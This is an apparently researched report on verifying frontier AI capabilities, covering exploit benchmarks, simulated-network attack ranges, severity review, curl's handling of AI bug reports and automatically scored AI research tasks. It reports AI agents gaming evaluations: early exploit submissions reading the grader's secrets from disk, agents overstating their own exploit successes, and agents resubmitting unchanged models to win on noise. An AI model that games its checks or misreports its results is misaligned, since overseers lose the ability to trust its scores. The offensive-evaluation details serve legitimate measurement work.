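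Differential execution can also reject correct answers. An input might trigger the intended bug and then hit a second one that also crashes the fixed build. Other bugs rarely cause a crash, as Lee and Brumley found with bugs in the part of a browser that translates web scripts into machine code. Such a bug can produce wrong code without an illegal memory access, so AddressSanitizer and the crash comparison both miss it.

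### Returning a secret

A crash doesn't show that an attacker can control the program. To test for control, an evaluator can use a challenge-response check. Similarly, if someone claims they can open your safe, you can lock a random number inside and ask them to read it to you, and you can check their answer without knowing how they got in.

ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's benchmark, applies this idea to V8, the engine that runs web scripts in Chrome and Edge. V8 has a sandbox meant to keep a malicious script away from the rest of the program's memory. In one test, the grader puts a random 64-bit number outside the sandbox and gives the exploit the number's address. The exploit passes if it returns the number.

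There are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible numbers, so a billion guesses would have about a one in 18 billion chance of including the right one. A model can't realistically pass this check by guessing.

A submission might still earn credit without showing the ability the test is meant to measure. In early prototypes, submissions could read the grader's secrets from disk, so Lee and Brumley disabled the functions that allowed it. The grader also draws new secrets for every submission and runs the test three times, with a different memory layout each time. A submission must pass all three rounds to earn credit. In the main experiment, 429 submissions contained a fixed memory address that the model had guessed or seen earlier, and none earned credit, because the addresses changed between rounds.

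The three-round rule makes the check less complete. An exploit that works 80% of the time would pass all three rounds only about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), though a model can submit it again and keeps any credit it earns.

To earn the highest award, an exploit must run the attacker's own instructions. The grader generates a random name, and the exploit must give that name to the program's main thread, which an ordinary web script cannot do. If the name matches, the attacker's instructions almost certainly ran. The test rejects some real successes, including exploits that run their instructions on a different thread.

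CyberBinGym puts a secret on a separate machine running the vulnerable program and checks whether the model can supply it. Wijayadi and colleagues call a match "necessary but insufficient", because it doesn't show how the model got the secret. The model might have used a weakness in the test environment, or a feature of the program that already lets users run commands. They read the record of each apparent success to rule this out, which takes expert time that the automatic check was supposed to save.

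### How far current models get

Many security tests count a crash as success. ExploitBench instead divides an attack into 16 achievements, called flags, and groups them into five tiers. A program checks every flag, with no language model as judge.

The benchmark has 41 V8 bugs, all reported since 2024 and all patched. For each bug, the model gets a short description and the developers' fix, and it has 300 turns to get as far as it can. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each bug and counted a flag if any of the three runs earned it. The table gives the number of bugs on which four of the nine models reached each tier, with the last tier split into its two flags:

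| What the exploit achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and Brumley found a moderate gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in triggering bugs (37 against 27), but a much larger one in running the attacker's own code (18 against 0). GPT-5.5 did run the attacker's code on one bug when they tested it in OpenAI's own coding tool, which suggests that some of a model's ability only appears with the right software around it.

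Checking an exploit is much cheaper and faster than producing one. A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average, and the runs that got past the sandbox took about two hours to do so. Grading a submission takes a few seconds at most. Most of the effort went into preparation, because Lee and Brumley had to build the grader into V8 and package each bug with the exact software it needed.

Anthropic ran a broader test on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually tests software by feeding it unusual inputs. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. They graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a complete control-flow hijack (tier 5), in which the attacker decides what the program does next.

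Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, roughly twice as many as either earlier model, and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also completely hijacked ten separate, fully patched targets, while neither earlier model had hijacked any.

The same jump appeared in an Anthropic test on Firefox bugs that the developers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic designed and ran both tests on its own models, so Lee and Brumley's results are a useful outside check.

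CyberBinGym reports results for models released after Mythos Preview. Its agents get a program before and after a security fix, only in compiled form, without the source code or a description of the flaw. They must work out what the fix changed and then attack the older version. GPT-5.6 triggered the target flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and produced a working exploit in 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered the flaw in 85 and produced an exploit in 6, while Kimi K3 triggered it in 64 and produced no exploits.

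These figures don't mean that the newer models are weaker than Mythos Preview, because the tasks are different and the ExploitBench models could read the source code. The scores also depend on how the evaluator sets up the test. With three attempts instead of one, GPT-5.6's rate of working exploits on a subset of 20 tasks rose from about 12% to 25%. Wijayadi and colleagues also took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited in the main test and rebuilt them with standard defences switched on. GPT-5.6 then succeeded on only two.

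### Flaws that nobody has found

Every bug in CyberGym, ExploitBench and CyberBinGym was already known, and developers had worked out how to fix it, so a model may have read about it in training. Lee and Brumley's changing secrets stop a model from copying addresses out of a published exploit, but not from remembering the general method, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

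A test on known bugs can still show that a model is better than experts at writing exploits, but not that it is better than people at finding bugs, because people found all of them first. In one case, Mythos Preview exploited a bug with an approach that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for it had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about. Differential execution can't confirm one, because there is no patched build to compare against. AddressSanitizer can, because it needs only the program and an input, so it works even if nobody has found the flaw before. Zero-days can therefore add difficulty levels above expert to a test, with the model supplying the input that demonstrates the flaw.

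Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days because Mythos Preview had nearly reached the top of their existing benchmarks. They also wanted to rule out memorisation, and a model can't have memorised a report that nobody has written. The model may have read about a similar bug in another program, or someone may have found the same bug and kept it secret, but the model still had to find the bug in the tested program for itself.

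In each run, the model worked in a container that held the program and its source code and had no internet access. Its prompt was essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected bugs, and either produced a report and a demonstration or concluded that there was no bug. Different runs started from different files so that they wouldn't all find the same bug.

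About 1,000 of these runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is a fairer measure of what the discovery cost.

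A bug that nobody has found isn't necessarily hard to find. As with Erdős problems, nobody may have looked. Shakevsky and colleagues found three vulnerabilities shortly before the same flaws were publicly disclosed, which suggests that other people could find them too. To argue that finding a zero-day takes more than expert skill, an evaluator needs evidence that capable people have searched the code.

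There is good evidence that many years of ordinary work had failed to uncover some of the bugs that Mythos Preview found. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that has been the subject of entire research papers on automated testing. Carlini and colleagues say that every automated tester and human reviewer had missed it. A stronger comparison would give a team of experts the same code and the same $20,000 to look for these bugs. Without that comparison, we don't know how well such a team would do.

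An evaluator could turn this into a graded test by choosing heavily examined, fully patched programs and defining in advance which effect counts as success. Crashing a program would rank below taking complete control of it. As with an unsolved conjecture, a failure would be ambiguous, because the program may have no flaw of the required kind.

These rungs change over time. Once developers have fixed and published a flaw, information about it is available to later models. If AI systems remove the easier bugs first, the remaining bugs in the same program will be harder for a model to find in 2027 than in 2026. This may already be happening. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that publicly recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the release of Mythos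 Preview, but we can't tell from the figures alone which discoveries came from AI.

Outsiders also have to wait for the evidence. When Anthropic published its study, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, and releasing the others would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a document. It is practically impossible to create a different document with the same hash, so when the company releases the document, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed since April. But the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real. Until the repairs are finished, the public has to trust Anthropic about most of the certificates, which the company could check in seconds.

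### Attacks that do not crash the program

In 2026, attackers could log in to more than 212,000 devices with full administrator rights because of a flaw in telnetd, a program for remote access. The flaw involved no memory error, so AddressSanitizer could not have caught it. Antiproof is a system that searches for both kinds of flaw, and its checks extend the challenge-response idea to those that involve no memory error.

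Shakevsky and colleagues distinguish a proof of vulnerability from a proof of exploitability. A proof of vulnerability makes a specially prepared copy of the program break a security rule. A proof of exploitability has to work from the outside, on a realistic installation of the whole system, and give the attacker a new power. They have a separate verifier for each power:

- Reading files: the verifier puts a secret in a protected file, and the attack has to return it.
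- Writing files: the verifier supplies a secret, which has to appear in a protected place.
- Running code: the verifier leaves a script that records a secret when it runs, and the attack has to make the target run it.
- Bypassing a login: the verifier releases a secret only if a request reaches a protected page without logging in.
- Misusing the target's network access: the target itself has to send a secret to a listener that the verifier controls.
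- Shutting down the target: the verifier checks whether the target has crashed, stopped responding or got stuck.

The last of these doesn't rely on a secret, so it is the easiest to satisfy by accident. A badly configured target might stop responding under ordinary use.

In a scan of 50 widely used projects, Antiproof flagged 17,574 places in the code as possible vulnerabilities. For 510 of them, it produced a proof of exploitability that automatic verifiers accepted. The scan cost $2,828, or less than $6 per accepted proof. Shakevsky and colleagues selected 100 findings for manual review, so at least 410 of the accepted proofs were checked only by the verifiers. By publication, 12 vulnerabilities had received official public identifiers.

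The reliability of those 410 depends on the installations. A language model prepares each one from the project's documentation, and if it turns off a protection that real users keep on, the verifier will accept an attack that would fail in practice. To prevent this, Shakevsky and colleagues reviewed every installation by hand, which is still much less work than reviewing every finding because one installation can serve many findings. The verifiers leave out cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, and some systems are hard to test this way because they depend on hardware or outside services that are hard to imitate.

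*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses similar planted secrets for web applications. Its verifiers check for eight effects, including changing a database and gaining administrator rights. The attacking agent runs on a different machine from the target and can't reach the listeners that record a successful attack, so it can't fake the signal itself. On WebExploitGym, the paper's set of 25 real vulnerabilities, the system produced confirmed exploits for 10 when given the facts from the public security notice, and for 4 when it had to find the flaw unaided.

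Oke and colleagues also let agents judge their own exploits on a separate set of artificial test cases. Only 42% of the agents' claimed successes were real, and only 19% for a simpler agent. The paper reports 100% precision for its own verifier, but "by construction", meaning that the figure follows from the design and was not measured.

They call the verifier "mechanism blind" because it confirms the effect of an attack but not which flaw caused it. For tasks that require reproducing a particular flaw, they added a check that the successful request matches the known vulnerability. The limitation matters much less to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break in, because a model that steals the secret through a different flaw in the target has still broken in.

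Establishing the cause can take a lot of work. *CROSSPLOIT* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can adapt an exploit for one version of a web program to an older version that security databases don't list as vulnerable. No single signal works for all web attacks, so each vulnerability has its own verifier. For an attack that steals data, the verifier looks for a planted database entry. For one that slows a program down, it compares how long the program takes to process the harmful input and a harmless input of the same length. In one example, the harmful input took 7.26 seconds and the harmless one took 0.004. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers applied the official fix to the older version, which confirmed that it came from the same flaw.

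After CrossPloit's automatic check, two people decide whether each success came from the intended vulnerability. Reviewing a result took 14.2 minutes on average, so the 127 tasks take about 30 hours for each system tested. The agents' attempts cost about 40 cents each. In a pilot study, people who successfully adapted exploits by hand took a median of 17 minutes, only slightly longer than the review. The full check therefore takes substantial human time, even though a program can confirm the effect of each attack automatically.

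## Which parts of a cyber attack cannot be confirmed this way?

A working exploit proves that an attacker can make a particular installation do something forbidden. It doesn't show whether the flaw matters to the people who use the software, whether the attack would succeed against defenders trying to stop it, whether anyone would notice it, or how much damage it would do. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a whole operation has to assess all of these, and a program can check only some of them.

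### How serious a flaw is

Security teams usually grade vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical. The grade depends on the code, how many people run it, whether the flaw affects the default settings and what access an attacker must already have. AddressSanitizer could print the same report for two flaws that deserve very different grades, because one is in a server that faces the internet and the other is in a tool that only administrators can run.

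Anthropic used both a model and people to judge the severity of the bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found. After each search, Carlini and colleagues asked another copy of the model whether the reported bug was "real and interesting", to remove bugs that would affect only one user in a million. They then sent the most severe findings to professional security contractors. The contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

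These percentages measure agreement between a model and some experts. If the model rates a flaw critical and a contractor rates it high, running the program won't show which rating is right. The contractors saw only findings near the top of the scale, so the review also can't show how often the model underrates a flaw.

A larger review had worse results. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, by 22 May 2026 Anthropic and independent security firms had examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real, but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. The first 198 reports may have been unusually clear cases, or the later reviewers may have been stricter. The model had rated 6,202 findings high or critical in total, and if the same 62% rate applied to all of them, about 3,900 would be correctly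 rated.

Expert review is also slow, because a security firm has to reproduce each bug, assess its severity and write a report for the developers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates by the same date and judged 1,726 of them valid. Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the other 21,119. "Valid" is a modest standard, because Anthropic also counts real bugs that the software's developers decide not to fix.

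### What the developers of curl concluded

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations by its developers' estimate. Like many others, the project used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities (a bug bounty). Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained repeatedly about worthless reports written with AI, and heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026) notes that he ended the bounty programme on the reporting platform HackerOne. A person with a language model can write a convincing report in minutes, but the developers may need hours to establish that it is wrong.

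By May, the reports had improved. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a flood of high-quality reports from researchers who use AI well. AI tools other than Mythos had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but someone else ran the scan and sent him the results.

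The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. According to its method note, "confirmed" meant that the source code had been read a second time, not that the program had been made to fail. Stenberg and curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug. The team counted the other three as false positives because they described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains.

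Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". One scan of one program is weak evidence for that, as he partly concedes. Years of automated testing and several AI tools had already removed the easier bugs from curl, so the scan was likely to find few bugs however good the model was.

In November, curl received a much longer list from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. This time each claim came with a reproducer, a file or script that demonstrates the problem. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's first verdicts, which the table sets beside those from May:

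| Verdict of the curl team | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| No bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

In November, 41 of the 45 claims (91%) identified a real problem, compared with two of five in May. The reproducers may be part of the reason, although May's five claims are too few for a firm comparison and the service may use a different model. But only five of the November claims (11%) were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Ordinary bugs made up 80%, compared with an average of about 43% for reports to curl earlier in the year.

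A reproducer shows what a program does, but someone still has to decide whether the program should do it. For memory errors, the rules of C settle this, so a detector can work without human help. For most other behaviour, the developers have to say what they intended. One of the November claims described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and its proposed patch would have created the very vulnerability it described.

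The developers can also change what they count as a vulnerability. Before the November verdicts, the curl team decided to raise its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some unlikely problems that once qualified now count as ordinary bugs. A model that submitted the same reports about the same code could therefore score lower on such a test a year later.

### Attacking a whole network

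Most real attacks need more than one exploit. An intruder may have to explore a network, steal passwords and move through several computers before reaching anything valuable. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, argues in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that single-task tests are useful but don't capture how attackers chain these steps together.

Evaluators test it in a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones to score partial progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would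 need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

Checking the final result of a 32-step attack is as easy as checking a single exploit, because a program only has to compare the data the model returns with the planted data.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on this range in April 2026. The table includes that result and later ones on two other AISI ranges:

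| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

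The April version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. The improvement from three complete attacks to six could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five.

Cooling Tower provides better evidence of progress. This range includes operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish it, and AISI noted that the model got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial part. A score of "failed" would have suggested that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, which AISI had not tested. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version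 had finished the range three times.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the whole of The Last Ones, and that GPT-5.6 Sol got the best result. The simulation tests whether a model can do a few days of skilled work without help. If an expert can finish it in about 20 hours, it doesn't test for ability above expert level.

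### What a simulated network leaves out

A cyber range can have a perfect verifier at the end even if its network is much easier to attack than a real one. In April, AISI said that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. AISI restated these limitations in July.

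Other evaluators had similar complaints. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, also from July, quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that tests cover the "most bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He said his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells a competing kind of test, so he has a reason to be dismissive, but AISI's results support him. GPT-5.5 solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower cyber tests once the institute removed a limit on how much text the model could process. AISI had already warned that environments without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

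Zero Energy is AISI's attempt at a harder network. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says it has "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The model has to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator account. The hash is a scrambled form of the password, and an attacker can use it to log in. A run passes if the model supplies the correct hash, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

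Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try and on every later one. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Nobody had planted a route, so at first a failure could have meant that no route existed, just as a failure to prove an unsolved conjecture could mean that no proof exists. Once the first success showed that there was a route, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became evidence that it had missed something it could have found.

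However, the route depended partly on an error in the router's settings. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer computers. The verifier correctly accepted the hash, but a pass no longer showed that a model could get in from outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version. The corrected network may not be solvable from outside.

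Some differences from a real company made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulated network, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or incident response. Unlike most companies, it also had no cloud services or real users, though this did not necessarily make it easier to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Haigh also said that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

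### Defenders, detection and damage

If a security team were defending against the attack, the model would have to finish before the team noticed it and shut it out. If that took the team ten hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have finished in time, but a median run would not. If it took four hours, all 12 runs would have failed unless the model worked faster. The same model could therefore score anything from 0% to 100% depending on the defenders, and a result would hold only for the team and tools in the test.

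It is even harder to confirm that an attack would go unnoticed. An alert proves that a defender's tools detected the attack, but if there is no alert, the evaluator knows only that those particular tools missed it. The claim that nobody would notice is universal, like the claim that a program has no holes. An evaluator can count how often a model avoids a chosen set of detectors, but a real organisation may use different ones or have an employee who happens to look at the right log.

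Evasion is worth measuring separately because it may not improve along with other attack skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model averaged 100% success on network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

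No range measures damage, because the attack stops when the model has the data or the password hash. The damage after that depends on what the attacker wants and how quickly the victim can recover from backups. Real incidents give some idea of the scale. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack left some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions down for days. But such an incident can't be repeated with a different model, and it is hard to know how much worse the AI made it. Estimates of damage therefore rest on expert judgement, as severity grades do.

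### What a test above expert level would cost

Evaluators can build whole-attack tests that are harder than The Last Ones and still check the result in seconds. Nearly all the cost is in building the test. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. After that, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price.

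Whether such a test is above expert level has to be established separately. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, at second hand, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. That is some evidence, but a design review is weaker evidence than an attempted attack on the network. To justify calling the test above expert level, an evaluator would have to give skilled human attackers the same starting point, several weeks and an incentive to succeed, and record that they failed. This would be expensive, but the evaluator would have to do it only once for each version of the range.

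Adding human defenders would raise the cost of every run. If three people watched the network throughout 12 runs of 15.4 hours, they would work about 550 hours in total, or nearly 14 working weeks for one person. Their wages would far exceed the model's $2,000 bill, and the evaluator would have to pay them again for each new model. The defenders would also learn from earlier runs, so later models would face a better team. An AI defender could be reset between runs and would probably cost much less, but the evaluator would have to show that beating it predicts success against people.

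## Which parts of AI research can be scored automatically?

An attack on a network ends with stolen data, which a program can compare with the original. AI research has no such end point, because many kinds of work contribute to a better AI system. Evaluators can check some of them much more easily than others:

- Optimising a stated metric: someone specifies a number, such as the time it takes to train a model, and the researcher improves it.
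- Implementing a specified experiment: someone describes an experiment, and the researcher writes the code and runs it.
- Choosing and interpreting questions: the researcher decides what to study, what evidence would settle it and what the results mean.

A program needs almost no human help to score work aimed at improving a metric, but it can check only part of an implementation. For open questions, the most informative checker so far is an expert who has already spent months on the same question.

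### Improving a number

Training adjusts a model over many steps to reduce the error in its predictions, called the loss. If someone changes the training code, a program can measure whether the model reaches the same loss sooner or a lower loss in the same time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this kind that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The score is the original running time divided by the new one:

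| Who rewrote the code | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3x |
| Skilled human, with 4 to 8 hours | about 4x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 52x |

If the original code took 52 minutes, the human's version would take 13 minutes and Mythos Preview's would take one.

An evaluator can measure speed-ups beyond what human programmers can achieve, because timing a program doesn't require understanding it or knowing the fastest possible version. The number of operations a chip can do per second limits how fast a program can run, and randomness in the data limits how low a model's loss can fall, but neither limit depends on human ability.

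Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. If the starting code had been twice as slow, the same finished programs would have scored about 104x and 8x. Comparing the two programs is more useful than either multiple alone, because Mythos Preview's program would be 13 times as fast as the human's from either starting point.

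Even so, a skilled person would need at most a working day to reach 4x. A team of specialists with a month would probably do better, but nobody has reported by how much. The test shows that Mythos Preview can beat a day of expert work, but not that experts couldn't write a program as good as its own.

A score based on running time is only as reliable as the correctness checks. A program that skipped half the training would finish in half the time, and only those checks could detect the omission.

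METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, built RE-Bench, an early set of AI research tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe it as seven automatically scored machine-learning engineering problems for comparing AI agents with human experts under time limits. They also list later experiments in which agents beat human baselines, including one on training a small language model quickly.

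### Agents that search for training methods

Some metrics measure a model's behaviour instead of its speed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the job of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

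1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and the scores so far, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used in AI training.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. It disqualifies the method if the model has become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

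The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent can't do well by neglecting one benchmark. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and does nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0.

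For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The researchers never saw a score before submitting, though, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored methods, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. It compares people's first guesses with a search guided by a cheap verifier. Researchers who could also test 150 versions might do much better, but the study paid them $150 an hour, so they would cost far more than an agent at about $4 an hour.

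The benchmarks are only proxies for good behaviour. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. When they optimised several, the top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. If the methods had no effect and each result were a coin toss, all ten would beat the untrained model about once in 1,000 times. But agents can't optimise against a failure nobody has noticed, because no benchmark measures it.

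### How many runs it takes to detect a small gain

Training involves chance, such as in the order of the data, so the same code gives a slightly different result each time. This variation makes it hard to tell whether a new method has made a model slightly better, but it hardly matters for a 52x speed-up.

Suppose a researcher runs the old method n times and the new method n times. Write σ for the standard deviation between runs of the same method, which is a measure of how much they vary, and δ for the true gain. The number of runs needed for each method is approximately:

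n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the gain equals the standard deviation, n is 15.7, so the researcher needs 16 runs of each method, or 32 in total. A gain half as large requires 63 runs of each method, and a gain a tenth as large requires about 1,570.

Testing whether one idea works with 32 training runs takes 16 GPU-hours if the model trains in 30 minutes on one GPU, which would cost $64 at $4 an hour. If one training run of a frontier model cost $100 million, 32 runs would cost $3.2 billion, which no developer would spend to test one idea.

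Noise also inflates the best score in a long search. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top scorer would still appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' best scores are too high for this reason. Some agents tried to exploit the noise, and 26 of the 39 cheating cases in the study involved resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Retesting the winner on new data removes this bias, as long as nobody uses the new results to choose the winner.

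Developers can save money by testing ideas on small models instead of repeating large runs, but then they have to assume that the gains will carry over to larger models. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. That is encouraging, but their small models had only about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and frontier models are probably far larger than any they tested.

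A result from an earlier Anthropic project carried over less well. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The scores were correct for the small models tested, but Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

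Some work on large models is cheap enough to test directly. In an early study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Each attempt added a short round of training to an existing model, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. An evaluator could repeat a test like this many times, but it would give little evidence of whether an AI can improve the long and expensive training that comes before this short round.

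### Code that passes its tests

If someone has already specified an experiment, a verifier can compare the result with a known answer. The benchmark CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and checks whether the model's results match the paper's findings. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

New code is usually checked with a set of tests. METR (2026) studied how well such tests predict whether developers would accept the code, using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs whose tests miss some edge cases. The Decoder reports that four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to three projects. After adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half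 of the contributions that passed the tests.

That adjustment was necessary because maintainers also reject some good work. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, METR used human-written contributions as a baseline. The site lists poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to do the main job as reasons for rejection. If code passes the tests but fails to do its main job, the tests are unsound, whereas rejecting untidy code that works shows only that the maintainers wanted something the tests weren't meant to check.

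The maintainers' standard may be too strict for evaluating AI research, because an experiment may need to run only once and its code doesn't have to be easy to maintain. The standard may also be too lenient, because research code with a mistake in it can still produce a believable result. For example, a training script that accidentally includes the questions later used to test the model can run without errors, pass tests of each function and report an excellent score. To catch the mistake, someone has to check how the experiment works as well as whether the code runs.

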